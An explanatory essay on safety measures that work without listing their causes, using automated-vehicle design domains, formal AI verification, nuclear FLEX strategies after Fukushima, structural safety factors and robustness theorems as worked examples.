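# Safety measures that do not depend on listing the conditions they protect against

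## What a safety guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A general defence is a safety measure designed without first listing the conditions it protects against. Nuclear plants in the United States keep portable pumps and generators that can restore cooling regardless of why it was lost. Structural engineers make a beam stronger than the expected load requires, and an automated vehicle stops when it cannot continue its trip. In much other safety engineering, engineers list the conditions a system will meet, then design and test for those. Mathematical proofs of safety also rely on a description of these conditions, and some researchers now want such proofs for AI systems. Whether general defences can make up for what the description omits depends first on what the description contains.

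### The operational design domain

For automated vehicles, the list is called the operational design domain (ODD). It states the conditions in which designers intend a system to work, written as attributes with permitted values. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE, and covers weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road and traffic. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, has proposed a computer language for these descriptions in *OpenODD*. In a small example there, rain can be none, light, moderate or heavy; wind can be calm, moderate or a storm; and a road can be a city road or a motorway. Designers then add constraints, for instance that the vehicle may use a motorway only when there is no rain. Every combination of values is either inside or outside the domain.

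A domain for a delivery vehicle, invented here for illustration, might have four attributes:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Values outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | city road, motorway | unpaved road |
| Weather | dry, light rain, light snow | heavy rain, heavy snow, fog |
| Light | daylight, street lighting | unlit darkness |
| Traffic | low or medium density | high density |

If heavy snow starts to fall, the vehicle leaves its domain. The designers foresaw this and marked heavy snow, one of the values of their weather attribute, as not permitted. They can fit a sensor that measures snowfall and program a response.

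An unlisted condition affects safety, but no attribute of the stated domain describes it. Suppose a lorry spills some of its liquid cargo, leaving a slippery film along several hundred metres of motorway. The road is still a motorway, the weather is dry, the sun is up and traffic is light, so all four attributes have permitted values even though the vehicle loses most of its grip.

Longer lists of driving conditions help, but ASAM, citing the British taxonomy BSI PAS 1883, says that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. A "complete" operational design domain (ODD) can therefore only mean that the designers have classified every attribute in their chosen vocabulary as inside or outside the domain.

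*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport, distinguishes two ways of writing a domain. In a restrictive definition, the designers list what the vehicle may meet, and everything else is outside the domain, including conditions for which the vocabulary has no word. In a permissive definition, they list what the vehicle may not meet, and the status of a condition without a word is undefined. A restrictive definition formally settles who is responsible for the spilled cargo, but it does little to protect the vehicle on the road, because software that compares four measured values with four permitted ranges will find all of them in range and report that the vehicle is inside its domain.

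Designers also cannot solve the problem by adding "no spilled cargo" to the conditions in a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). Connected Places Catapult recommends that an ODD contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle is committed to them. An ODD that includes motorways but excludes being overtaken fails this test because another driver may overtake at any moment, and one that excludes spills fails for the same reason. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for writing ODDs, does not cover the monitoring of attributes.

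### A proof holds if its model holds

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property the system should have. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with an example of how the system can fail.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for AI systems in general. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, would give these systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, including how the system's outputs change it. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative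 to the world model.

The guarantee is "relative to the world model", meaning the verifier establishes that the system is safe if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, which engineers call over-approximation. For example, a model might allow the car in front to brake at any moment. Over-approximation works well for a known variable with unknown behaviour, but it cannot supply a variable that nobody thought of. Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that the model needs.

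Verifying the world model against the basic laws of physics, an ambitious option that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, would not remove the condition either. They concede that even perfect laws do not determine the initial state of the world, which someone has to infer from data. Whether there is oil on this stretch of motorway is part of that initial state.

One reply to the charge that the world is too complex to model is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair point, because people can criticize and test a written assumption, but it doesn't address conditions that nobody wrote down.

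A guarantee can account numerically for doubt about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 97 per cent for an eight-hour shift and about 6 per cent for a hundred such shifts. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof supports only the bound. Using the formula requires a value for ε, and the contribution of unlisted conditions is the hardest part to estimate because nobody has recorded how often they occur.

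### The delivery vehicle and the spilled cargo

The best-known proofs about road vehicles use a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They derive rules that prevent collisions under "reasonable" assumptions about other road users, but rule out any promise that a self-driving car among human drivers will never be in an accident. The proof requires all traffic participants, not only the vehicle under study, to satisfy certain constraints (*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, 2024).

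One RSS rule sets the gap to the vehicle in front. When both vehicles travel at speed v, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − v² / 2B

Here ρ is the follower's response time and a is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. The follower can brake with a deceleration of at least b, and the leader brakes with a deceleration of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the follower travels before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the leader's braking distance.

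Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated this gap for a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the engineers of the delivery vehicle assume that it can brake with at least 0.6 g on a dry road, and that no leader brakes harder than 1 g, the four terms are 12.5, 0.4, 59.5 and 31.9 metres, which gives a gap of about 41 metres. For a wet or lightly snow-covered road they might assume only 0.3 g, which raises the gap to 100 metres. The engineers have then proved that if the vehicle always keeps the gap for the current weather and brakes when the leader does, it cannot run into the leader anywhere in its domain.

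The delivery vehicle now drives onto the film of spilled cargo, 41 metres behind a car whose wheels pass just beside the film. The delivery vehicle can then brake at only 0.1 g. Nothing happens if the car ahead keeps driving, but if it brakes as hard as the model allows, the delivery vehicle would have needed a gap of 338 metres and will crash unless it can steer clear.

The proof shows only that there is no collision if braking stays at or above 0.6 g and the other assumptions hold. On the film that condition fails, so the proof is still correct but does not establish whether the vehicle will crash, and neither outcome would confirm or refute the theorem. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that "the vehicle is proved safe" while it is on the film.

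The formula contains braking figures but no terms for road type, weather, light or traffic. The list of attributes was the engineers' reason for believing those figures. The spill makes a braking figure wrong without changing anything on the list. Koopman and colleagues give further examples. Water splashed from a puddle onto the brakes lowers b, and a boulder that falls in front of the leader can stop it more abruptly than B allows. The formula has no figure for other events, such as a road that has buckled between the two vehicles.

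They also found a different kind of gap, in the mathematics itself. The original formula compares where the two vehicles stop, so it allows a case in which a follower with much better brakes passes through the leader while braking and still stops behind it. They added a condition to exclude this. A careful reader could find this error, unlike the spill, by studying the equations alone.

The proof needs its assumptions because nobody would use a vehicle that always assumed the worst. Koopman and colleagues calculate that the required gap is 695 metres at their lowest braking figure, 0.05 g, and they doubt that other road users would put up with distances of this order on a warm summer day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a driver who allowed for every extreme could not drive at all.

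### What can stand in for a list of causes

If the proof depends on braking, the vehicle can check braking directly. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might exercise its brakes now and then to see whether they still perform as before. A weak result would count the same whether the cause was oil, ice or a worn brake pad, and the designers need not have thought of any of them. This small measure is a general defence, and it has the three parts by which one can describe any other:

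- **What triggers it.** Measured braking falls below 0.6 g.
- **What it does.** The vehicle slows down and widens the gap, or stops.
- **What it assumes.** The test comes before the vehicle needs to brake hard, the measurement is right, and the traffic behind leaves room to slow down.

The trigger is defined by a lost function, here the ability to brake, rather than by the cause of the loss. A safety measure can also be defined by the size of the disturbance it withstands. A beam with a safety factor of two can bear twice its expected load, so it will hold under one and a half times that load, whatever the source of the extra weight. This kind of margin does not need to be activated because it is always present.

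The third substitute is a safe state that the system must be able to reach. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, apply this idea to vehicles that a remote operator drives over a mobile network. The connection can fail because of masts and network load that the manufacturer does not control, so they do not try to guarantee it. Instead, they let the vehicle drive only where it could still bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, without the operator.

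*Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses decision theory to model planning for conditions one cannot name. The ordinary agent acts as if the true model of the world must be among those she is considering, however often events have surprised her. An "introspective" agent cannot name the missing models either, but she knows that some may be missing. She values each action as a weighted average of the result she expects under the models she has and a value she assigns to unknown outcomes. The weight depends on the action, so she can prefer actions that expose her less to what she has not thought of. Designers of general defences reason in much the same way, and for them too, both the weight and the value of the unknown are matters of judgement.

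Supporters of general defences favour different approaches. Some want operators to be able to restore lost functions. They argue, as the US nuclear industry did with its FLEX strategy after the Fukushima accident, that operators who can bring back cooling and power need not have predicted what disabled them. Others want a safety margin, arguing that spare strength protects against errors and loads left out of the calculations. A third group wants the system to test its assumptions during operation and, if one fails, switch to a simpler behaviour that relies on fewer assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch such a design for automated vehicles, with a smaller core specification for the backup.

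Sceptics answer that each of these defences also relies on a list of conditions, implicit in its trigger and its assumptions. For example, Connected Places Catapult notes that a device that monitors whether a vehicle is inside its domain has its own design specification, and may miss an event outside that specification, such as an asteroid landing on the road.

The two sides disagree on four questions, all of which apply to the delivery vehicle. Will anything on board detect the loss of grip before the vehicle has to brake? If the vehicle then stops, is a motorway lane covered in oil safe to stop in? Will the backup work, given that it may rely on the same tyres and brakes? How much of the guarantee still applies once the vehicle is outside the conditions covered by its proof?

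## Preparing for a lost function: portable equipment at nuclear plants

In the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, one flood disabled several means of cooling at once. The US nuclear industry afterward adopted FLEX, a strategy that uses portable pumps and generators.

### What happened at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the generators and switchgear that served these reactors, along with the seawater pumps that carried away their heat.

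A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. Without power, operators could not keep enough water on the fuel, and it melted in all three reactors over the next few days. The pools where the plant stored used fuel also lost their cooling. They held enough water to prevent damage, according to the *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012) from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry association.

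The tsunami was larger than any in the plant's design basis, the set of events that rules require a plant to withstand. The staff had to improvise, so they carried in car batteries to power instruments and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but by then the fuel in the first reactor had melted. One air-cooled diesel generator survived at unit 6, and operators used it to cool units 5 and 6, where the fuel stayed intact. Those two reactors stood on higher ground, and they needed much less cooling than the others because they had been out of operation for months.

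### Why start from the loss

After such an accident, engineers can enlarge the design basis by assuming a bigger wave and building a higher wall, which protects the plant up to the new limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts that predictions of earthquakes and floods may be improving, but argues that some chance of a worse event will always remain, and calls the range of events beyond the design basis "essentially unlimited". Engineers from Westinghouse and from an owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, also consider it impossible to plan for every such condition.

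The possible causes of an accident may be unlimited, but they do much of their damage in the same few ways. The institute names two consequences as the most harmful to reactor safety: the loss of electric power and the loss of the ultimate heat sink, which is the sea, river, pond or air that finally absorbs the plant's heat. A portable pump helps after a flood, an earthquake or a fire if it still works and someone can connect it, while a higher wall helps only against water.

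Engineers can also calculate how much cooling they need without knowing what stopped the installed pumps. A standard approximation for the heat that a reactor produces after shutdown is

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t⁻⁰·² − (t + T)⁻⁰·²]

Here P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had run at full power before shutdown, both in seconds. Under the institute's guide, plants assume at least 100 days at full power. A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts would then produce about 29 megawatts of heat one hour after shutdown and about 12 megawatts after a day.

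Operators can remove this heat by letting water boil away. Heating a kilogram of water from 25 °C and turning it into steam takes about 2.6 megajoules, so they would need about 40 tonnes of water per hour at first and about 16 tonnes per hour a day later. These amounts depend on the reactor's history and the time since shutdown, so they would be the same after a tsunami, a grid failure or an event nobody has yet imagined. A plant can therefore buy the pump, fit the pipe connection and train the crew years in advance.

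Nuclear plants suit this approach unusually well because physicists understand the source of the danger, a few functions are enough to control it, and the heat falls steadily after shutdown, which gives operators hours to act. The delivery vehicle on the spilled cargo has only seconds, so nobody could bring it backup brakes in time.

### The assumed starting state

Engineers still need a starting point for designing the equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute assumes that every reactor on the site has lost power from the grid, with no prospect of getting it back for a long time, and that every installed emergency generator has failed. The plant has also lost normal access to the ultimate heat sink, because the pumps that moved the water no longer run, though the water is still there. The Institute assumes "no specific initiating event" for these failures.

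Together, these losses make up an extended loss of alternating current (AC) power and of normal access to the heat sink. The plant still has its batteries, and electronic converters can draw a small amount of AC power from them. All reactors are assumed to have been running at full power when the event began, since this leaves the most heat to remove, with only the minimum shift on site.

Other assumptions are more favourable. The reactors have shut down successfully, no unrelated failure or attack occurs at the same time, and everyone on site is able to help. Installed equipment designed to withstand earthquakes, floods and high winds still works, apart from the power sources and pumps already counted as lost. The institute acknowledges that engineers cannot put limits on every important input for such events. The starting state is a reference case for choosing equipment and calculating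 deadlines, but operators may have to use the equipment in other conditions.

From this state, the plant must preserve three functions:

- **Core cooling** keeps the fuel in the reactor from overheating.
- **Containment** keeps radioactive material inside the strong structure around the reactor.
- **Spent fuel cooling** keeps the used fuel in the storage pool under water.

FLEX does not cover repairs to the damaged plant because, according to the institute, the work would depend on the particular damage, which nobody can know in advance.

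### Three phases and spare sets

The response has three phases. Operators first rely on installed equipment, then use portable equipment stored on site, and finally use equipment brought in from elsewhere until they can restore permanent supplies of power and water.

How long the installed equipment lasts determines how quickly the portable equipment must be ready. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers begin with a gap analysis, in which they calculate how long the batteries, steam-driven pumps and protected water tanks could maintain the three functions, and which would run out first. If the batteries would, operators can make them last longer by disconnecting everything they can do without. Operators need instruments to control the plant, but each one drains the batteries. For pressurized water reactors, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggests a minimum of six measurements: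 the water level and pressure in the steam generators, the pressure and temperature of the reactor's cooling water, the pressure in the containment, and the level in the spent fuel pool.

The institute also asks each site to keep one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors, a rule known as N+1. A site with two reactors would normally have three portable pumps, three sets of power supplies and three sets of hoses and cables. It may instead use one pump large enough for both reactors and keep a second of the same size. A site with two different methods of performing a function does not need a spare for each.

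Portable pumps need somewhere to attach, so each plant prepares a primary and an alternate connection point for water, and two ways of supplying power to essential equipment. The primary point is a permanent fitting that accepts both the plant's own equipment and equipment from off site. The alternate may require some dismantling, such as taking the cover off a valve, if the crew has time. One acceptable way to add water to the spent fuel pool is to run a hose over the edge.

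Much of the remaining guidance deals with practical obstacles. Crews need torches, radios that work without the plant's normal power, and keys or cutters for locked valves. If ventilation fails, opening the back doors of an electrical cabinet may cool it enough. Procedures also rank water sources from cleanest to dirtiest, because dirty water can foul the steam generators. Operators use raw water once the better sources have run out.

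### Palo Verde, hour by hour

Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station's *FLEX Integrated Plan* (2013), a draft with reviewers' comments in its margins, applies this scheme to a particular site. According to NS Energy, the plant has three reactors and is 50 miles west of Phoenix.

In each reactor, water under pressure carries heat from the core to two steam generators, where the heat boils a separate supply of water. After a total loss of AC power, the core's heat still produces steam, which drives a pump that feeds more water into the steam generators. The pump starts automatically and is working within a minute, and its controls run on battery power.

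One hour after the event begins, the control room declares an extended loss of AC power. Operators then start lowering the reactor's temperature and finish disconnecting equipment from the batteries.

The next deadline is for cooling the room that houses the steam-driven pump. The room is watertight, lies 20 feet below ground and heats up once ventilation stops. The engineers calculated that it would stay below 150 °F (66 °C) for the first four hours. Its most sensitive component, a control panel, can tolerate 160 °F (71 °C). Operators open the door, and by the fourth hour they must have two industrial fans blowing outside air through flexible ducts. Two 10-kilowatt diesel generators, on carts that two people can push, power the fans.

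The crew then connects larger portable equipment: 500-kilowatt generators and a pump that adds water to the reactor's own cooling circuit. When the main storage tank for the steam generators runs dry, operators switch to another tank, and they set up a second pump to feed the steam generators. The plan assumes additional staff from the sixth hour and full staffing after 24 hours, so the people already on shift have to manage everything before the sixth hour.

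In the final phase, a much larger, 4,160-volt generator arrives from an off-site response centre. The industry runs two of these centres and aims to deliver equipment to any US plant within 24 hours of a call, according to Southern Company. A diesel pump takes over from the steam-driven one. Operators then restore one of the plant's normal shutdown cooling systems and a path to the ultimate heat sink.

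Other plants use different equipment for the same functions. At the two-reactor South Texas Project, the operating company, STPNOC, installed two FLEX generators on a roof in advance because crews would have difficulty moving equipment after a flood. STPNOC's *Notification of Full Compliance with Order EA-12-049 for Mitigation Strategies* (2016) also describes problems the company found only while working out the details. When it checked the finished procedures against its staffing, it found that an event at both reactors would require two more maintenance workers than the emergency plan's minimum shift provided. One source of backup water was so hot that someone would have to vent its tank for at least seven hours before releasing water into the hoses, to keep steam from entering them along with the water. The company found that a person on shift at each reactor could do this, and it placed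 steam suits and hearing protection nearby.

A general defence therefore requires much specific preparation. The engineers at South Texas needed to know the temperature of the water in that tank, even though they did not need to know why the normal pumps had stopped. Engineers can learn such facts by studying the plant carefully, but no amount of study will produce a complete list of external events. Whether stored equipment would survive such an event and start is a separate question.

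### From an order to a rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US plants, made this approach compulsory on 12 March 2012 with Order EA-12-049. The order required the three phases, with enough off-site resources in the last one to sustain the functions indefinitely (NRC, 2012). The industry association published its guide that August, and the NRC endorsed it with comments. Operators had to submit plans by the end of February 2013 and carry them out within two refuelling cycles or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. Both South Texas reactors complied by December 2015.

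The order modified the licences of particular plants. To apply its requirements to plants in general, the NRC added a section, 10 CFR 50.155, to its regulations. The commissioners approved it three to two on 24 January 2019, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. Existing plants had until September 2021 or September 2022 to comply, depending on which other orders they had received. The NRC withdrew Order EA-12-049 on 9 September 2022.

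The text in force in July 2026 appears in eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under it, the operator of a power reactor must:

- maintain strategies for preserving or restoring the three functions across the whole site, on the assumption that the plant has lost all AC power and normal access to the ultimate heat sink;
- arrange outside help to sustain those functions indefinitely, or until the site can manage without the strategies;
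- keep equipment with enough capacity for the task, and give it reasonable protection against natural events as severe as those in the design basis;
- maintain separate guidelines for preserving the same functions after an explosion or fire has destroyed large areas of the plant;
- train staff, and provide a reliable way to read the water level in each spent fuel pool remotely.

The requirements narrow once a reactor has permanently closed. For designs that cool themselves without pumps, the starting assumption is slightly different, the loss of their normal heat sink. One of them, the AP1000, can maintain all three functions for 72 hours without AC power, so the NRC's 2012 order required its operators to plan only for the final phase.

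In the regulation, the NRC specified the assumed losses and the functions to preserve, and left the equipment to guidance and to each plant's plan. The regulation does not mention portable pumps, spare sets or the three phases. An operator may change how it meets the requirements without NRC approval if it first demonstrates that it will still meet them and documents the change.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed formally defining events within and beyond the design basis by how often the initiating event occurs. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, gives December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule and lists sections 50.2 and 50.49 as the sections affected. Frequency is a sensible way to rank known events, but engineers can estimate it only for events they have identified. They don't need such an estimate to assume, as section 50.155 does, that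 power and the heat sink are already lost.

### Acting without a diagnosis

The nuclear industry began organising emergency work around functions three decades before Fukushima. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. They saw a high water level in one vessel and concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it, and about half the core melted.

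At that time, plants organised their emergency procedures by event, with one for a broken cooling pipe, for example, and another for a broken steam line. These procedures had the same weakness as a list of driving conditions. Operators had to identify the accident before they knew which instructions to follow. If they misjudged it, they followed the wrong instructions, and if several things had failed in a combination no one had foreseen, there might be no suitable instructions.

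After the accident, the NRC required plants to revise their procedures, and groups of plant owners developed versions based on symptoms and critical safety functions. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, operators monitor six functions: keeping the nuclear reaction shut down, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, maintaining containment, and keeping the right amount of water in the cooling circuit. For each function, operators use instrument readings to follow a short decision tree to a colour, ranging from green for satisfactory to red for an immediate threat. If every steam generator is low on water and too little is flowing in, the heat removal function turns red and operators follow the procedure for restoring the flow, whether the pumps have flooded, a pipe has broken or somebody has closed the wrong valve.

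When operators can identify the accident, instructions written for it usually bring the plant to a safe state more efficiently, so procedures for specific accidents remain in use. Function-based procedures protect the plant when the diagnosis is wrong or impossible. In *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies*, Loesch, Sallade and Robertson (2022) define diagnosis as complex reasoning from symptoms to the reason for a failure, which excludes responding to an alarm or carrying out an "if this, then that" step. Under their guidance, a plant may rely on a manual action to treat equipment under maintenance or testing as available only if that action requires neither diagnosis nor repair.

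Symptoms can also mislead operators, as the high water level did at Three Mile Island. Plants therefore also gave operators more direct measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the core and how close that water is to boiling.

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's FLEX guidance, operators continue to follow the symptom-based emergency procedures, which refer them to separate FLEX guidelines when portable equipment is needed. The crew must recognise that the power will stay off for a long time. The institute calls this an important decision because a crew that spends too long trying to restart generators may miss the deadlines for the portable equipment.

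Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station set four conditions for declaring an extended loss of power: grid power is gone, all emergency diesel generators have failed, both additional blackout generators have failed, and there is any doubt that operators can restore 4,160-volt power within four hours of the event. None of these conditions depends on what caused the loss.

Checking the two blackout generators still takes time, because they stand about a mile from the first reactor's control room and someone has to start them by hand. One reviewer accepted that an hour had been enough when a single reactor lost power, but asked why it should be enough for three, since the crew of the last reactor would first have to find out that neither generator would start. Any extra time this takes reduces the four hours they have to get the fans running in the pump room.

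## Leaving a margin for what the analysis does not contain

Portable pumps help only if a crew recognises the loss, has time to act and can reach the equipment. Engineers build in a safety margin beforehand, usually by applying a safety factor to the expected load, so it does not depend on a crew's response.

Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but explicit safety factors are much more recent. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to a manual of 1858 and reports that in the 1860s a German railway engineer, A. Wöhler, recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. A margin can also be a fixed amount, such as the minimum distance air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

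### Five sources of failure

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics five things that a safety factor should compensate for:

1. loads above those the designers foresaw;
2. material weaker than they foresaw;
3. a faulty theory of how the part fails;
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about;
5. human error, for instance in the design.

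Engineers can measure variation in loads and materials by weighing lorries and breaking samples of steel, then fit a probability distribution to the results. The other three items are errors in the engineers' own knowledge. Hansson argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on these errors, so engineers cannot accurately correct a calculation for the chance that it is wrong.

Hansson illustrates the point with an imaginary shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. This is a persuasive argument for having some lifeboats, but it doesn't limit how many. Any estimate might be wrong, so the same reasoning would also support a second and third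 set. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* acknowledges that reserves have a drawback, using the example of a tree with a thick stem, which survives storms but may lose the competition for light to taller, weaker neighbours.

Toxicologists also use safety factors where their theory is weakest. In 1954 two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed setting the acceptable daily intake for people by dividing the highest dose that causes no harm in animals by 100. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, times 10 for differences among humans. Yet they do not know how much dividing by 100 lowers the risk, because nobody knows how the body responds to very low doses. Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that toxicologists and engineers had ever discussed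 the problems they share.

### A beam with a factor of 1.8

Modern structural codes often split the safety factor in two, one part for the load and one for the strength. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give the simplest form of the rule:

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

S is the effect of the load, R is the resistance of the part, and the factors γ_S and γ_R are each at least 1. Engineers typically set S at a high value that the load stays below in 95 per cent of cases, and R at a low value that the material exceeds in 95 per cent of cases, so the rule already includes a margin before they apply the factors.

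Suppose a beam 6 metres long rests on supports at both ends and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre, roughly two tonnes per metre. The bending effect is greatest in the middle, where it equals the load per metre times the length squared, divided by 8. This gives 90 kilonewton-metres. With γ_S = 1.5 and γ_R = 1.2, the beam must be able to resist at least 90 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 162 kilonewton-metres, an overall factor of 1.8.

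Now suppose three things go wrong together. The load is 20 per cent higher than the designers assumed, the steel is 10 per cent weaker, and an arithmetic error hid a further 25 per cent of the load. The bending effect rises to 135 kilonewton-metres and the resistance falls to about 146, so the beam holds whether or not the designers foresaw this combination.

But the calculation covers only bending. If nothing braces the top edge of the beam, it may twist sideways and buckle under a smaller load. Engineers need a separate calculation for buckling, with its own safety factor. Hansson's entry gives the general rule that safety factors should cover every mechanism that can threaten the structure.

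### The case for probabilities instead

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, an article in the library of the American Society of Civil Engineers, rejects the safety factor and argues that engineers should use the probability of failure instead. It reasons that load and strength both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value of that ratio has no engineering significance beyond showing roughly where the distribution lies.

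A small calculation shows the force of this objection. Suppose the average strength of a part is 60 units and the average load is 30, a factor of 2. If both follow independent bell curves, the probability of failure depends on

β = (60 − 30) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of strength and load. With standard deviations of 6 and 3, β is about 4.5 and the part fails in about four cases in a million. With 12 and 9, β is 2 and the part fails in more than two cases in a hundred. The safety factor is the same in both.

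The structural engineer T. V. Galambos offers a milder version, in which designers who use safety factors already reason about probabilities without writing them down. The factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research on how structures behave. If so, they contain evidence, but mostly about structures like those engineers have already built.

Probabilities are hard to estimate in the tails of distributions, where failures happen. Hansson notes that test data on materials often cannot distinguish between two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal. The same problem can arise with loads. If both curves have the same average load and a standard deviation of 20 per cent of that average, they give similar probabilities that the load will exceed 1.5 times the average (1.3 per cent for the gamma and 1.6 per cent for the lognormal). At 2.5 times the average, the lognormal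 probability is about fifty times the gamma probability. A calculated failure rate of one in a million may therefore depend heavily on which curve the engineer chose.

According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, two probabilistic codes that are about equally justifiable can imply failure costs that differ by several orders of magnitude. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder (2014) argues that a Bayesian approach, in which probabilities also express the engineer's own doubt, should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still rely on other measures, such as designing structures to be robust.

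Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and compare the effects of safety measures. In most applications, though, it cannot give an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

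That division of labour seems right for moderate errors, but a factor of 1.8 cannot make up for a missing support or a load recorded at a tenth of its true value. The factor therefore covers human error, the fifth item on Hansson's list, only up to a certain size. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur regard gross error in design or construction as the greatest risk to the public, and believe that too much emphasis on partial safety factors hides this risk.

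### Theorems with the same form

A safety factor is a rule of thumb, but control theory and computer science have proven results that, as with the beam, depend on the size of a disturbance, whatever its kind.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, concerns feedback loops. Engineers model most of a system and leave something out, perhaps the flexing of a metal arm or a lag in a valve. The omitted part receives a signal from the modelled system and sends one back. The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. Suppose the modelled system has a gain of 4 and the omitted part a gain of g. A disturbance of size d comes back from its first trip round the loop with size at most 4g × d, from its second with at most (4g)² × d, and so on. If 4g is less than 1, these contributions add up to a finite total:

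d + 4g·d + (4g)²·d + … = d / (1 − 4g)

The loop therefore stays stable with any omitted part that is stable on its own and has a gain below 0.25. With g = 0.2, the total is at most five times the original disturbance, and with g = 0.24 at most twenty-five times. The engineers need some reason to believe that the omitted part's gain is below 0.25, but they don't need to know whether it is an arm, a valve or something they have never considered.

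Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989. A system has this property if its deviation from the desired state obeys

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(U)

where β is a term that starts from the initial deviation and fades away, U is the largest disturbance, and γ(U) shrinks to zero as U does. For example, let x be the delivery vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. The steering corrects half of the deviation per second, while something pushes the vehicle sideways at a speed u:

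dx/dt = −0.5x + u

If u never exceeds 0.1 metres per second in either direction, the vehicle ends up within 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 metres of the centre. This limit is the same whether the push comes from a crosswind, a sloping road or a soft tyre, and a push twice as large doubles it to 0.4 metres. On the spilled cargo, however, the tyres lose their grip and the steering coefficient falls from 0.5 towards zero. This changes the equation, not just the value of u, so even a slight, steady push can carry the vehicle out of its lane.

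The third result comes from distributed computing, where several computers exchange messages to agree on a value. Some may have Byzantine faults, the most severe kind, which means they may crash, send different values to different partners, or cooperate to deceive the rest. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that, when messages carry no signatures, reaching agreement despite f such computers requires at least 3f + 1 computers in total. Tolerating one faulty computer therefore takes at least four computers, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

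With only three computers, A may tell B to go while C reports that A told it to stop, and B cannot tell whether A or C is faulty. A larger group can use overlapping majorities. If up to f of 3f + 1 computers are faulty, f may never reply, so a computer can rely on only 2f + 1 replies. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 members, since 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1, and at least one of the shared members must be working correctly. Because this depends only on how many computers are faulty, nobody has to list the ways a computer can go wrong.

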